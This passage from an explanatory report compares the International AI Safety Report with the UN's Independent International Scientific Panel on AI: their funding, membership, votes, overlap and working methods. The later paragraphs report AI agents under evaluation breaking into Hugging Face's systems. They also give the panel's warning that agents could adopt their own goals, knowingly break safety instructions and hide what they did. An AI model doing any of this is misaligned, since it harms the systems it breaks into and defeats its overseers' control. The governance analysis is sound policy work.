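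Britain therefore probably pays most of the cost, although it is unclear how much that is or who pays for the staff at Mila. The secretariat is perhaps the closest the 2023 plans came to producing an international body with an office in Britain. But other governments have no say in its budget or staffing, and a British minister could close it without asking them.

The report's influence on policy is hard to measure because it makes no recommendations that could be traced in legislation. Governments do circulate it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents the second edition to Australian readers and names the country's panel member and contributing organisations. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of that edition's forewords, linking AI safety in developing countries to fair access to data and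 computing power. These examples show that officials outside Britain considered the report worth being associated with, but not that it changed any decision.

### The UN's own panel

The UN has since created a second scientific body, backed by a much wider membership. Governments agreed on the idea in September 2024, and on 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution setting up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which the panel reports, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Under the resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel is to write one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and shorter thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. Like Bengio's report, the panel summarises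 existing research and does not prescribe policies.

The panel has 40 members. António Guterres said they came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies, according to the Philippine outlet Inquirer. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. It voted 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). An American official objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel and said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel only writes reports and has no authority over AI. Two of its members are American, and all members serve in a personal capacity.

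The resolution left the panel's working methods vague because governments could not agree on them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In May 2025, during the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise between scientific independence and political legitimacy. A committee of experts would draft the annual report, and a separate advisory council could review it and add footnotes. The panel's first report went further towards independence than this proposal. Its members took full responsibility for the text and described it as their "broad consensus", which did not commit any one of them to every point.

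| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate science, its effects and possible responses | Emerging risks of the most capable AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI |
| Who chooses the scientists | An elected bureau, largely from governments' nominations | Bengio | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | Bengio | The panel's 40 members |
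| Length of a cycle | Eight years for the sixth assessment | About a year, with updates in 2025 | A year, with thematic briefs |
| American government's position | Took part in the sixth assessment | Took part in the first edition, then withdrew its support | Voted against the members' appointment |

The panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office and the week before governments discussed AI in Geneva. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced it as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. Whether it was the first depends on what "global" means, because Bengio's team had already published two full reports with support from countries on every inhabited continent. But most UN members had not been invited to Bletchley, and the panel includes scientists from countries such as Burkina Faso,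 Cabo Verde and Uganda.

### Whether the two bodies duplicate each other

The safety report and the UN panel share some of the same people. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the second safety report. Balaraman Ravindran, another UN panel member, was India's nominee to the safety report's advisory panel in July 2025. Because of this overlap, governments should give agreement between the two bodies less weight than two independent opinions.

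Bengio tried to divide the work with the UN panel. The first safety report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but his team dropped these subjects from the second, partly to complement the panel's work. The panel's Preliminary Report covers them or related subjects among its seven areas, which also include economics, health, education, culture and children's safety. The two bodies overlap fairly little in these areas.

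They overlap much more on the risks of frontier AI. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma", for instance, but define it differently. In the safety report, policymakers who act too early may get stuck with measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave society exposed. In the summary of its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) mentions only the danger that waiting for evidence may leave it too late to act. A government reading only the UN's version would see a stronger case for acting soon. The difference may come from summarising rather than disagreement, particularly as Bengio helped to lead both.

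The UN panel then devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control, which already had its own section in the safety report. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief on 21 September. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together that summer in a real system, not in a laboratory.

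The panel was more careful about the future. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not take the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable either. It concluded that the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cyber security. It was more concerned that current training methods could lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they had done.

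The United Nations describes the panel as an early-warning system, but the panel published its brief two months after the incident. That is still fast for a UN body, and it was possible partly because the panel released the brief before it had been edited. Unlike an inspectorate, a scientific panel has no right to demand a company's records or question its staff, so it has to rely on what the company and outside investigators disclose.

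The safety report and the UN panel duplicate each other's work on loss of control, and one could reasonably leave the subject to the other. The safety report has a secretariat inside an institute that tests unreleased models. The UN panel has a mandate from the General Assembly and presents its findings directly to a meeting open to every member state. Its first comprehensive report is due in time for the second such meeting, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.
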